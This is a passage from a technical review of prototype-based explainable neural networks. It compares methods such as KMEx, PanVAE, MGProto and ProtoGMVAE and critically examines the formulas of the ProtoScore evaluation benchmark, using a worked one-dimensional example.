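The most common approach is to find clusters and give each one a prototype. The standard algorithm, k-means, assigns every instance to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its instances (the centroid), and repeats these steps until nothing changes. This lowers the average squared distance from each instance to its nearest centre, which is R₂ with the encoder held fixed.

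In the example, k-means can find the best free pair, 0.5 and 3. But if it starts from 0 and 1, it assigns the rare group to the centre at 1, moves that centre to 1.36 and stops. The average squared distance is then 0.327, and neither centre is near the rare group. Running k-means from several starting points makes this result less likely.

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) uses k-means to convert an ordinary classifier into a prototype classifier. The method, KMEx, keeps the trained encoder and discards the final layer. It runs k-means separately on the encoded training instances of each class, with the same number of centroids per class. A new input receives the class of the nearest centroid. To show a centroid to the user, KMEx displays the training image closest to it. KMEx thus covers the dataset by letting the displayed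 prototype differ from the computed one. In the example, the classifier would compare inputs with 0.5 while the user saw an instance from 0 or 1.

Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx on seven image datasets with five prototypes per class, or twenty per class for CelebA, which contains celebrity faces that the network classified as male or female. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network on all seven. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, it fell from 85.6% to 85.3%. Accuracy depended heavily on the clustering algorithm. With bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two, it fell from 99.4% to 75.1% on handwritten digits and from 86.6% to 26.4% on sketches. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this algorithm's centroids are less likely to lie where the data are concentrated.

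Ordinary training doesn't produce representative prototypes without such a step. The last layer of a standard image classifier has one weight vector per class, and Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, show that these vectors can be treated as prototypes that the network compares with its input. They measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the encoded instances of its class, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The average was about 0.5 on three datasets, while one k-means centroid per class scored between 0.79 and 0.93. The centroids' high scores are expected, since each centroid is the mean of the data it is compared with. The weight vectors' low scores are more informative, because they mean that a network can separate classes well using vectors that point far away from the data.

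### Ghost prototypes

Gautam and colleagues also checked whether the prototypes of existing models have any data around them. They define a ghost prototype as one that is never the most similar prototype for any training instance of its class. For K classes with L prototypes each, the ghost rate is

1 − (1/KL) Σ_k Σ_l [prototype (k, l) is the most similar of all KL prototypes for some training instance]

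where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The formula is slightly more lenient than the definition, because it accepts a training instance of any class. A prototype that attracts only instances from the wrong class would escape the count.

KMEx was compared with ProtoVAE and with a version of ProtoPNet that averages over the image so that its prototypes represent whole images. ProtoVAE learns its prototypes together with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a distribution over points instead of a single point.

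| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 61.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 58.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 49.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 22.1% | 64.2% | 0.0% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 15.6% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 69.5% | 33.5% | 0.0% |

A fourth model, FLINT, learns an interpreter network alongside the classifier. Its average ghost rates were between 16% and 25% on the clothing, STL-10, sketch and face datasets. Its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 36 percentage points on the sketch and face datasets.

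Gautam and colleagues explain ghosts as prototypes that lie outside the data or in a thinly populated region. This can't fully explain ghosts in ProtoPNet, whose training projects each prototype onto a training instance. That instance is then at distance zero from the prototype, so no other prototype can be closer to it. The prototype can be a ghost only if another prototype occupies the same spot, or if the encoder changed after the last projection. Duplicates are a likely cause on the digits, where the ProtoPNet prototypes that Gautam and colleagues picture vary little within several classes.

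They also describe ghosts as prototypes that the classifier never uses, which is true only of a nearest-prototype classifier such as KMEx. ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE add up the weighted similarities to all their prototypes, so a ghost can still affect the score even though it is never the nearest prototype and is a poor example to show the user.

KMEx's ghost rates of zero follow almost automatically from its method, since every k-means cluster normally has members. A ghost rate of zero also doesn't establish that the prototypes cover the dataset, because it only rules out prototypes without data. In the line example, prototypes at 0 and 1 are each nearest to many instances, so neither is a ghost, but no prototype represents the rare group. ProtoScore has a separate metric for coverage, Input Completeness.

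### Diverse prototypes that miss the data's variety

Many designers try to cover the dataset by making prototypes different from one another. Gautam and colleagues measure this diversity by computing how similar each prototype is to every prototype in the set, including itself, and converting these similarities into shares that add up to one. They then calculate the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is near 0 if a prototype resembles only itself and near 1 if it resembles all of them equally, so lower scores mean more diversity. KMEx scored 0.000 on six datasets and 0.026 on CelebA, ProtoPNet scored between 0.12 and 0.72, and FLINT scored at least 0.94 on every dataset.

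These scores should be interpreted with caution, because each model's score relies on its own measure of similarity. KMEx uses negative distance, so stretching its latent space tenfold would improve its score without changing which instances each prototype represents. One result suggests that the problem is real. When Gautam and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's prototypes with k-means centroids in the same latent space, the score got worse on six of the seven datasets, rising from 0.172 to 0.335 on the digits, even though they judged that the digit prototypes looked far more diverse.

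Gautam and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't depend on latent distances. The faces in CelebA have labels for 40 attributes, such as hair colour or glasses. They represented each prototype by its nearest training image and counted how many attributes appeared among the prototypes as more were added. ProtoPNet reached 32 attributes with 12 prototypes and gained no more after that. FLINT captured the fewest attributes with both the smallest and the largest number of prototypes. When k-means centroids replaced the original prototypes, the count kept rising for every model. As the number of centroids grew, the correlations between their attributes also came closer to those in the training set, and FLINT improved most.

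So a loss term for diversity doesn't guarantee that prototypes capture the variety people see in the data. FLINT's improvement is especially strong evidence of this because its latent space didn't change. The encoder had already separated the attributes well enough, but FLINT's own prototypes didn't reflect that separation. However, any selection of faces, even a random one, will display more attributes as it grows, so a comparison with random faces would make the counts easier to interpret.

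### Making prototypes span a volume

ProtoVAE's diversity term pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles and unit length. Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, point out that prototypes can satisfy this condition while all sitting in a small part of the space. Their alternative penalises a small volume:

L_vol = (1/K) Σ_k 1/√det(G_k), with G_k = Φ_kᵀΦ_k

The columns of Φ_k are the prototypes of class k, and √det(G_k) is the volume of the slanted box they span. In two dimensions, the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1 and have a loss of 1. The prototypes (3, 0) and (0, 3) are also at right angles, but they span an area of 9 and have a loss of 1/9.

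This formula does not include the data instances. A larger volume always lowers the loss, so only the other terms of the training objective keep the prototypes near the instances, and surplus prototypes can end up outside the data. Kjærsgaard and colleagues use this to choose the number of prototypes, deleting any that is never the most similar one to a training image. In their digit network, this test marked one prototype of a 9 for removal. The prototypes of a 1 distinguished left-leaning forms, right-leaning forms and traditional forms with a horizontal base.

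The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of instances around prototypes with the distances between prototypes, and lower scores are better. The new network, PanVAE, scored lower than ProtoVAE on all four datasets, for example 1.09 against 1.35 on clothing. However, the index falls as prototypes move apart, which is close to what the volume loss optimises.

They also measured coverage by drawing the smallest convex outline around the 100 images nearest to each prototype. For the class "bag", the outline enclosed 77% of the area of the whole class with PanVAE and 33% with ProtoVAE. These figures are for one class and come from a two-dimensional projection of a 256-dimensional space. A convex outline also ignores gaps, so prototypes at the two ends of a class can produce a wide outline even if most instances lie in the middle.

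Their face experiment is closer to the rare-group problem. In the UTK Face dataset, white men make up 23% of the images and Black women 9%. Averages over three runs were:

| Measure | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all faces | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| Accuracy, white men | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy, Black women | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Diversity of races among prototypes (entropy) | 1.26 | 1.43 |

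The accuracy gap between the two groups almost disappeared, partly because accuracy fell for white men. This is the best evidence here that wider coverage can help a minority, but the result depended on suitable images, in this case cropped and aligned faces. Kjærsgaard and colleagues warn that the loss function enforces visual variety, which may reflect differences in pose and background more than differences between people.

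### Prototypes as parts of a mixture

A further option is to fit a probability distribution to the data and use its components as prototypes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, do this for part-prototypes. (The boundary prototypes that ProtoScore excludes come from another paper by the same group.) In their model, MGProto, each prototype is the centre of a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and a class is a weighted sum of them:

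p(x | c) = Σ_m π_m max_{i,j} N(F_ij; p_m, Σ)

F_ij is the latent vector of the image patch at position (i, j), N is the Gaussian density around the prototype p_m, and the weights π_m add up to one within each class. Training estimates the prototypes and weights in turn. It first computes how much each prototype accounts for each stored patch, then moves the prototypes to fit their patches, with an extra term that pushes prototypes of the same class apart. On bird photographs, the extra term raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.2%.

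The weights solve a problem that MMD-critic has with small sets of prototypes. In the line example, a mixture could have a component at 0.5 with a weight of 0.9 and another at 3 with a weight of 0.1, so the rare group would have a prototype without appearing to be half the class. But MGProto stores only the ten patches from each training image that best match the existing prototypes, so its mixture represents the salient parts of birds rather than whole photographs.

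Using the weights to remove prototypes can also reduce coverage of the dataset. Wang and colleagues shorten explanations by keeping only the prototypes with the highest weights. Reducing the number from ten per species to one (from 2,000 to 200 in total) lowered accuracy only from 82.2% to 80.5%. Many low-weight prototypes show background, which is a good reason to delete them. However, a prototype for a rare plumage would also have a low weight, so this rule would delete it too, with almost no loss of accuracy.

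*ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) fits a mixture to whole images inside a variational autoencoder, which can decode each centre into a picture. The network computes the probability that an image comes from each component, and a linear layer predicts the class from these probabilities. The prototypes aren't assigned to classes in advance. With 100 prototypes for ten kinds of clothing, only six went to trousers, which vary little, leaving more for varied items such as dresses.

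To test coverage, Blanchard and colleagues trained networks to separate odd from even digits after randomly unbalancing the frequencies of the ten digits. Their network's 20 prototypes included all ten digits. ProtoVAE placed its prototypes mostly at the outer ends of the clusters. Many of them decoded to abstract shapes, and only a few were close to the test images. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that prototypes move to the outer ends because those positions are farthest from the wrong class. If so, training for classification alone pulls prototypes away from the positions that would represent the data.

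Blanchard and colleagues also measured the pixel difference between each image and the decoded picture of its prototype. On clothing, the mean squared error was 0.0023 for ProtoGMVAE, 0.0076 for ProtoVAE and 0.0071 for PanVAE. This measure is R₂ computed on images, so it avoids comparing latent spaces with different scales. It still averages over instances, so it can hide a poor match for a rare group. The variance among the prototypes of a class is a less reliable measure, because noisy prototypes can raise it. On the house numbers, PanVAE scored 0.0265 when some of its prototypes were pure noise, and 0.0022 after the researchers removed them. ProtoGMVAE scored 0.0057.

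The better coverage came with lower accuracy. ProtoGMVAE was 0.3 points less accurate than ProtoVAE on digits and clothing, 2.2 points on house numbers and 2.6 points on CIFAR-10. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a latent space that keeps similar-looking images together even when they belong to different classes.

### Few prototypes or close ones

All these methods face the same limit, which is the number of examples a person will look at. In the line example, the lowest possible R₂ depends on that number as follows:

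| Number of prototypes | Free placement | Real instances only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Three prototypes satisfy both assumptions perfectly in this example. On a real dataset, R₂ can keep falling as prototypes are added until every distinct instance is a prototype, and the set then no longer summarises the data.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how many prototypes to use. When Blanchard and colleagues raised the number of prototypes for clothing from 20 to 150, accuracy stayed between 91.3% and 91.6%, while the reconstruction loss fell from 16.5 to 15.2. Wang and colleagues deleted nine tenths of their prototypes and lost less than two points of accuracy. Gautam and colleagues found that most of their scores also hardly changed with the number of prototypes, although the number of attributes captured increased before levelling off. A designer who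 chooses the smallest set that preserves accuracy will therefore tend to choose one that represents only the common cases.

Bien and Tibshirani's λ sets an explicit penalty for each extra prototype, and the rule for deleting unused prototypes in *Pantypes* lets simple classes have fewer than complex ones, but neither determines how much a rare group matters. That depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know what a typical 6 looks like doesn't need prototypes of unusual 6s, but a doctor checking whether a network has learned a rare arrhythmia does need prototypes of the rare cases. For the doctor, a designer could run k-means separately on each known subgroup, or report the largest distance from any instance to its prototype alongside the average.

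## How ProtoScore turns the assumptions into scores

In ProtoScore, Monke and colleagues average nine scores, most of them computed from distances in the latent space. They measure coverage by dividing the encoded data into clusters and checking where the prototypes lie among them. Several of the scores rise when the prototypes cover the dataset better, but none directly measures how closely the prototypes resemble data instances.

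### From a trained model to a set of clusters

ProtoScore can evaluate only models that have a latent space. The user supplies the encoder f, the decoder g, the classifier h, the labelled dataset that trained them and the list of learned prototypes. The program then works through these steps:

1. Encode every instance x_i as a latent vector z_i = f(x_i).
2. Sort the vectors by their true class labels.
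3. Within each class, run k-means with 2 to 15 clusters and keep the number that gives the best Silhouette score.
4. Compute the centroid of each cluster.
5. Find the nearest prototype for each instance, and match prototypes with clusters in the same way.
6. Compute the nine metrics.
7. Average them with equal weights.

The Silhouette score compares a point's average distance a to the other members of its own cluster with its average distance b to the members of the nearest other cluster:

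s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point deep inside a tight, isolated cluster has a silhouette score close to 1, a point halfway between two clusters scores 0, and a point in the wrong cluster scores below 0. Scores range from −1 to +1, and higher is better, as checkatlas' *Silhouette Clustering Metric Analysis* explains. Monke and colleagues write twice that ProtoScore finds its clusters by "minimizing" this score, which would select the worst clustering. But their algorithm listing uses "optimizing", and elsewhere they treat a higher score as a sign of better clusters, so "minimizing" is almost certainly a slip.

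The search starts at two clusters because the Silhouette score needs another cluster to compare with. The scikit-learn implementation that Debian distributes stops with an error if there is only one. ProtoScore therefore splits every class, even one that forms a single group. For example, if the instances of a class lie evenly along a line from 0 to 4, two clusters give the best average score, about 0.63, compared with 0.59 for three. The two centroids are at 1 and 3, although nothing in the data separates the halves. ProtoScore may also split a long curved group of similar instances into several clusters, because k-means produces convex clusters and the Silhouette score, as checkatlas notes, suits convex clusters.

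Sorting by true labels also keeps instances that the network misclassifies in clusters of their true class. The clusters therefore show how the encoder arranges the labelled dataset, but not where the classifier's prediction changes.

### Twelve properties of explanations

ProtoScore takes most of its criteria from a general scheme for evaluating explanations. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers on explaining machine-learning models, published at twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new method, 33% supported it only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked plausible. Nauta and colleagues divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, the Co-12, so that researchers could test each one separately. ProtoScore uses seven of them:

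| Property | What it describes | In ProtoScore? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model | Yes |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | No: holds by design |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Yes |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Yes |
| Contrastivity | How well it distinguishes one class or event from others | Yes |
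| Covariate complexity | How hard its features are to understand | Yes |
| Compactness | Its size | Yes |
| Composition | Its format and organisation | No: the same for all prototype methods |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate probability information | Yes |
| Context | Its relevance to the user's needs | No: needs user studies |
| Coherence | Its agreement with prior knowledge | No: needs user studies |
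| Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or correct it | No: current models are static |

The reasons for leaving out Context and Controllability are sound, but the reasons for leaving out the other three are weaker. Monke and colleagues argue that Completeness holds by design in ante-hoc models because the explanation is the model itself. Their experiments compare two methods for time series, MAP (Model-Agnostic Prototype) and MSP (Model-Specific Prototype), and the argument doesn't apply to MAP. MAP, a method by Obermair and colleagues, gets its prototypes by decoding cluster centres from an autoencoder, while a separately trained classifier reads the time series directly. The prototypes therefore play no part in the classifier's predictions, and how much of its behaviour they cover is an open question.

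Coherence can be tested without user studies. Nauta and colleagues list two automatic tests, which compare an explanation either with annotated domain knowledge or with explanations from other methods. *EXCODER* (2026), which applies the Co-12 to explanations of time-series classifiers, uses agreement between methods. However, these tests only measure whether an explanation matches expectations. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an accurate explanation will differ from what people expect.

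ProtoScore's most consequential omission is composition, or how a prototype is displayed. Some methods show a decoded vector, some a real patch and some the nearest training image, and this choice determines whether the user sees real data. Monke and colleagues, however, hold that the way to display a prototype doesn't depend on the prototype method.

Monke and colleagues add two criteria because they find that the Co-12 miss properties specific to prototypes. Input Completeness turns the coverage assumption into a metric of how well the prototypes represent the training data. Cohesion of Latent Space concerns how cleanly the encoder separates the data into clusters. The authors add no metric for the resemblance assumption.

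### The nine formulas

In the table, p(x_i) is the prototype nearest to instance x_i, and μ_j is the centroid of cluster j. N is the number of instances, M the number of prototypes and K the number of clusters over all classes.

| Metric | Formula | Relation to the two assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Input Completeness | Share of the K clusters that have a representative prototype | Rewards coverage, as nearness to centroids |
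| Confidence | exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ‖z_i − p(x_i)‖) | Rewards coverage, as a small average distance |
| Covariate Complexity | Silhouette score of the prototypes within their clusters | Rewards prototypes well inside one cluster |
| Correctness | Share of instances for which the model gives the same answer as for the decoded p(x_i) | Needs prototypes that decode to valid inputs |
| Consistency | exp(−average distance between matching prototypes from different training runs) | Hardly any, apart from a need for decoding |
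| Continuity | exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ‖p(x_i) − p(x_i′)‖), where x_i′ is x_i with added noise | Hardly any |
| Contrastivity | Σ_{i≠j} ‖p_i − p_j‖ / (M(M − 1)) | None: rewards distance between prototypes |
| Compactness | exp(−0.08(M − 1)) | None: counts prototypes |
| Cohesion of Latent Space | (1/K) Σ_j s(μ_j) | None: scores the encoder |

Monke and colleagues state that every metric runs from 0 (poor) to 1 (best), but the formulas for three metrics don't guarantee that range. Contrastivity is an average distance and has no upper limit. Covariate Complexity and Cohesion use the Silhouette score s, which can be negative. Rescaling it to (s + 1)/2 would keep it between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't mention a rescaling, but no published value for Covariate Complexity is below 0.50, which would be the rescaled score of a prototype halfway between two clusters. The published values for Contrastivity lie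 between 0.24 and 0.70, so either the distances happened to be small or the calculation includes a normalisation that the formula omits.

### Metrics that favour the middle of the data

A prototype p_i represents a cluster C_j, for the purposes of Input Completeness, if it is closer to the centroid than the members of the cluster are on average:

‖p_i − μ_j‖ < (1/|C_j|) Σ_{z in C_j} ‖z − μ_j‖

The score is the fraction of the K clusters that have at least one such prototype. Monke and colleagues describe it as the proportion of training instances that the prototypes capture, but the formula counts clusters, so a cluster of ten instances affects the score as much as one of a thousand.

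The class of 100 instances on a line, with 45 around position 0, 45 around 1 and 10 around 3, shows how this works. Let each group spread evenly over 0.2 on either side of its centre, so that its members lie 0.1 from the centre on average. The best Silhouette score then comes from three clusters, one for each group. The formulas in the table give these results:

| Prototypes | Input Completeness | Confidence | Covariate Complexity | Contrastivity |
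|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 2.5 |

Input Completeness gives the same score to prototypes at 0 and 1, which represent groups that make up 90% of the class, and to prototypes at 0 and 3, which represent groups that make up 55%. This protects rare groups, provided that k-means gives them their own cluster. The pair at 0.5 and 3 minimises Li and colleagues' coverage term R₂ but scores worst on Input Completeness, because the prototype at 0.5 lies between two large groups and represents neither.

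Splitting every class also affects this metric. In the class spread evenly from 0 to 4, the best single summary by squared distance is the mean, 2. It lies 1 away from both centroids, while the members of each half lie only 0.5 from their centroid on average, so a model with this prototype alone would score 0. The opposite can happen in a latent space with many dimensions. If k-means splits a round cloud of points in 20 dimensions in half, the members of each half lie more than four standard deviations from their centroid on average, while the mean of the whole class lies only about 0.8 standard deviations from each centroid. One prototype at the mean would then represent both clusters. MAP had 20 latent dimensions on most of the datasets in the benchmark and MSP had 4, so the rule may be much easier to satisfy for MAP than for MSP.

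The number of clusters also limits the score. ProtoScore would split the ten classes of Li and colleagues' digit network into at least 20 clusters, so with 15 prototypes the network's Input Completeness couldn't exceed 0.75 unless some prototype represented two clusters.

The condition favours centroids over real instances. A centroid satisfies it unless all the cluster's members coincide, whereas a real instance must be closer to the centroid than the average member. A method that shows real but slightly unusual instances can therefore score 0. Prototypes can still satisfy both the condition and the strict form of the resemblance assumption, because the instance nearest the centroid is normally close enough. But a prototype identical to an instance has no advantage over a synthetic point at the same distance from the centroid.

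Confidence uses the exponential to turn R₂ without the squares into a score that falls as distances grow. It is therefore a second measure of coverage, but it gives large groups more weight than Input Completeness does. In the example, the pair that leaves out the rare group gets a clearly higher Confidence score.

The name is misleading, since the property in the Co-12 concerns information about probability. Monke and colleagues justify the formula by saying that the class of the nearest prototype determines the classification, which would make confidence in the answer and confidence in the explanation the same. Their own two methods don't work that way, since MSP has a dense output layer with softmax and MAP has a separate classifier. Even for a nearest-prototype classifier, distance to the nearest prototype is a poor guide to certainty, because an instance can be very close to one prototype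 and just as close to a prototype of another class.

Covariate Complexity treats each prototype as a member of its cluster and computes its Silhouette score. In the table, the prototype at 0.5 scores 0 because it is equally far from two groups, which lowers the average for its pair to 0.48. Monke and colleagues connect the score to a cluster's "purity", meaning how consistently it shows a single concept. But the score doesn't measure concepts, so a tight cluster in which the encoder has mixed two kinds of heartbeat would score well even though a doctor would find its prototype confusing. Monke and colleagues accept that user studies should complement this metric.

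### Sending the prototype back through the model

To compute Correctness, ProtoScore decodes the prototype of each instance into an input, encodes that input again and classifies it. The score is the share of instances that receive the same answer as their decoded prototype:

Correctness = (1/N) Σ_i [h(f(x_i)) = h(f(g(p(x_i))))]

The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Monke and colleagues also considered building a dataset with known prototypes and checking whether the method finds them. They rejected this test because a poorly trained model would receive a low score even if the explanation described it accurately.

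The formula assumes that a prototype decodes to an input the model can process normally. If the decoder turns it into a blur or an artefact, the encoder may place the result far from the original vector, and the model's output may change for reasons unrelated to how the classifier uses the prototype. This assumption is the closest ProtoScore comes to requiring that prototypes resemble data instances, but the requirement is weak because an unrealistic image passes as long as the model assigns it to the right class.

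Nauta and colleagues place this kind of test under output-completeness, the part of Completeness that concerns the model's output, rather than under Correctness. They use the term fidelity for agreement between the outputs of a model and of its explanation, and stress that fidelity does not evaluate correctness, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. Output-completeness also includes the preservation check, in which researchers give the explanation to the model as input and see whether the decision stays the same. ProtoScore's Correctness is very nearly a preservation check, so the benchmark measures a form of Completeness even though it leaves that property out on the grounds that it holds by design.

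García-Cuesta and colleagues' prototype that looks like a zero but has weights favouring the class "others" would probably get full marks for Correctness, because the network correctly classifies the zeros around it and would probably classify the decoded prototype as a zero too. The score would therefore not reveal the conflict between the prototype's appearance and its weights.

Monke and colleagues also write that, for ante-hoc methods, fidelity depends only on the autoencoder's reconstruction error. That is true if the classifier gives each instance the class of its nearest prototype. But a network that combines the distances to all its prototypes can give an instance a different class than its nearest prototype has, even if the decoder is perfect.

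An explanation can also score well above zero on this metric while showing nothing about one of the classes. ECG200, one of the datasets in the benchmark, contains 200 recordings of single heartbeats, 133 normal and 67 abnormal. If a classifier labelled all of them correctly and every prototype decoded to a normal heartbeat, Correctness would still be 0.67.

The consistency score also uses the decoder. ProtoScore trains more models under the same conditions, decodes their prototypes with their own decoders, and encodes the decoded prototypes with the encoder of the model under evaluation. It then measures how far each new prototype lies from the original prototype for the same cluster. The latent prototypes can't be compared directly because two networks rarely arrange their latent spaces in the same way.

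However, only the new prototypes are decoded and re-encoded. If a second training run produced an exact copy of the first model, its prototype p would become f(g(p)), which differs from p unless the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. Consistency therefore falls as reconstruction error rises, even when training is completely stable. Apart from this dependence on decoding, consistency has little to do with either assumption, since a method that produced the same unrepresentative prototypes every time would score well.

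### Spread, noise and number

Contrastivity is the average distance between pairs of prototypes. Like the volume loss in *Pantypes*, it rewards moving prototypes apart, even into regions without data. It also ignores classes, so two prototypes of the same class add as much to the score as two equally distant prototypes of different classes. The Co-12 property, however, concerns how well an explanation separates one outcome from another.

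Contrastivity can conflict with coverage. In the line example, the pair at 0 and 3 has three times the Contrastivity of the pair at 0 and 1, but lower Confidence. When the classes are far apart, prototypes at the centres of their clusters score well on both.

For Continuity, ProtoScore adds Gaussian noise to every instance, with a standard deviation of 5% of the average range of the values. It checks whether each instance's nearest prototype changes and, if so, how far apart the old and new prototypes are. If 5% of the instances switch between prototypes at a distance of 2, the average distance over all instances is 0.1 and the score is 0.90. A model with one prototype scores 1 wherever that prototype lies.

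Nauta and colleagues limit this kind of test to small changes that leave the model's response nearly the same, since an explanation ought to change when the decision does. ProtoScore's formula has no such condition, so it counts a switch against the model even if the noise has also changed the classification. Random noise is also a milder test than the compressed and adversarially altered photographs that misled ProtoPNet in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

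Compactness depends only on the total number of prototypes. The factor of 0.08 gives ten prototypes a score of about 0.5, which Monke and colleagues intend as a mediocre result. Four prototypes score 0.79, the 15 in the digit network would score 0.33, and 50 would score 0.02. Because the formula doesn't include the number of classes, one prototype per class scores 0.92 on a dataset with two classes and 0.49 on one with ten.

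In the overall average, Compactness penalises extra prototypes, much like Bien and Tibshirani's λ. With six clusters and four prototypes, adding a fifth that represents a new cluster raises Input Completeness by 0.17 and lowers Compactness by 0.06, so the average rises if the other metrics stay the same. With 30 clusters, Input Completeness would rise by only 0.03, and the average would fall. ProtoScore's trade-off between using few prototypes and covering the data is therefore set by a normalisation constant and equal weights, not by a judgement about what the user needs.

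Cohesion of Latent Space is meant to test whether the encoder provides a sound basis for prototypes, because a centroid is not very informative about data that don't form clusters. The metric doesn't use the prototypes themselves. As printed, the formula computes the Silhouette score of the centroids, which overstates how well the data cluster because centroids lie in the middle of their clusters. In the class spread evenly from 0 to 4, the instances have an average Silhouette score of 0.63, while the two centroids score 0.75.

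### What happens when the latent space grows

Confidence, Consistency and Continuity are exponentials of distances, so, like R₂, they depend on the scale of the latent space. For example, an average distance of 0.4 gives a Confidence of 0.67. If the encoder doubled every coordinate and the later layers compensated, Confidence would fall to 0.45 and Contrastivity would double, even though the network would classify every input as before and each instance would keep its nearest prototype. Correctness, Compactness and the three metrics that compare distances with each other (Input Completeness, Covariate Complexity and Cohesion) would not change.

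This matters when the models under comparison have different encoders. If the coordinates of two latent spaces have the same spread, distances grow with the square root of the number of dimensions, so distances in a 20-dimensional space would be about 2.2 times those in a 4-dimensional one. A Confidence of 0.80 in 4 dimensions would then correspond to 0.61 in 20, even if the prototypes represented the data equally well. In practice the spreads also differ. MAP is trained with an L1 regulariser that penalises large latent values, which would tend to shrink its distances. Dividing all distances by a typical distance between instances in the same latent space would remove much of the problem.

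Monke and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because it is easy to interpret and because cosine similarity, the main alternative, ignores how far apart two points in the same direction are. That is a reasonable argument for measuring distance, but Euclidean distances from different networks don't share a common unit.

### Other ways to evaluate prototypes

ProtoScore draws on *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023), which separates what a model's design guarantees from what researchers still have to test. Nauta and Seifert consider a part-prototype model's reasoning correct by design, since the prototypes compute the answer. In their view, the pictures that show what the prototypes represent don't have this guarantee. To test a picture, they suggest removing the matching image patches and checking whether the prototype's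 response falls. The test has to remove every matching patch, because a car with one masked tyre still has three that activate a tyre prototype.

Such tests can find large errors. Nauta and Seifert describe a comparison of display methods for ProtoTree, a model that arranges part-prototypes in a decision tree. With the usual method, which enlarges a coarse similarity map, 35% of the prototypes had no overlap with the bird in the photograph. With a more precise method, only 0.5% of the same prototypes had no overlap. ProtoScore works mainly in latent space, and its only check on decoded prototypes is the model's own response, so it would miss this kind of error.

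Their recipe also treats several properties more finely than ProtoScore does:

- For Compactness, they distinguish the prototypes used for one decision from those in the whole model, and recommend counting redundant ones.
- For Confidence, they separate confidence in the class, confidence in the explanation and the ability to recognise inputs unlike the training data.
- For Covariate Complexity, they use labels for parts of objects. For example, researchers can take the ten image patches most similar to a prototype and check how many show the same part of a bird.

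Because these tests are so detailed, many of them need annotations or human participants. ProtoScore needs only class labels, so it can be used on machine-sensor data that has no other annotations.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) implemented much of the recipe in QuanProto, a library of 22 metrics, 13 of them new. They applied it to ProtoPNet and two later part-prototype models. Quantus is a more general toolkit for many kinds of explanation. According to *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several types of data, Quantus sorts its metrics into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic. Monke and colleagues count 37 metrics in it, but most apply only to methods that score the importance of input features. They cite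 a survey of toolkits that found only three for prototypes, all focused on images. ProtoScore therefore fills a gap for whole-instance prototypes of time series, though several of its formulas need correcting.

### A prototype far from all the data

To see how ProtoScore treats a failure of resemblance, we can add a third prototype at position 13 to the pair at 0 and 1. Its nearest instances are almost 10 away, and every instance is closer to one of the other two prototypes. Gautam and colleagues would call such a prototype a ghost.

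Confidence stays at 0.75 because it averages over instances, and every instance keeps its old prototype. Correctness stays the same for that reason, and so does Continuity as long as the noise is too small to move an instance towards position 13. Input Completeness remains 0.67 because the stray prototype represents no cluster, and the clusters that already had a representative keep it. Compactness falls from 0.92 to 0.85, as it would with any third prototype. Contrastivity rises from 1.0 to 8.7 under the printed formula.

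Covariate Complexity does react, falling from 0.90 to 0.66, but it measures how clearly a prototype belongs to one cluster, not how close it is to the data. The stray prototype at 13 is 10 from its nearest group and 12 from the next, so it scores 0.17. That is higher than the score of a prototype at 0.5, which gets 0 even though it is only 0.3 from the nearest instances. Consistency may also react if the stray lands elsewhere in other training runs or changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it.

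Two tests in the Co-12 scheme come closer to measuring resemblance. Perceptual Realism, which Nauta and colleagues place under Composition, measures how similar generated explanations are to real samples. For images, researchers often use the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the latent space of a standard network. Connectedness, which falls under Continuity, measures whether a counterfactual is close to real instances and connected to one of them by a continuous path. Either test could apply to prototypes, but ProtoScore leaves out Composition and tests Continuity only with noise.

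A direct measure would need nothing that ProtoScore doesn't already have. Li and colleagues' resemblance term R₁, without the square and with the same exponential as Confidence, would become

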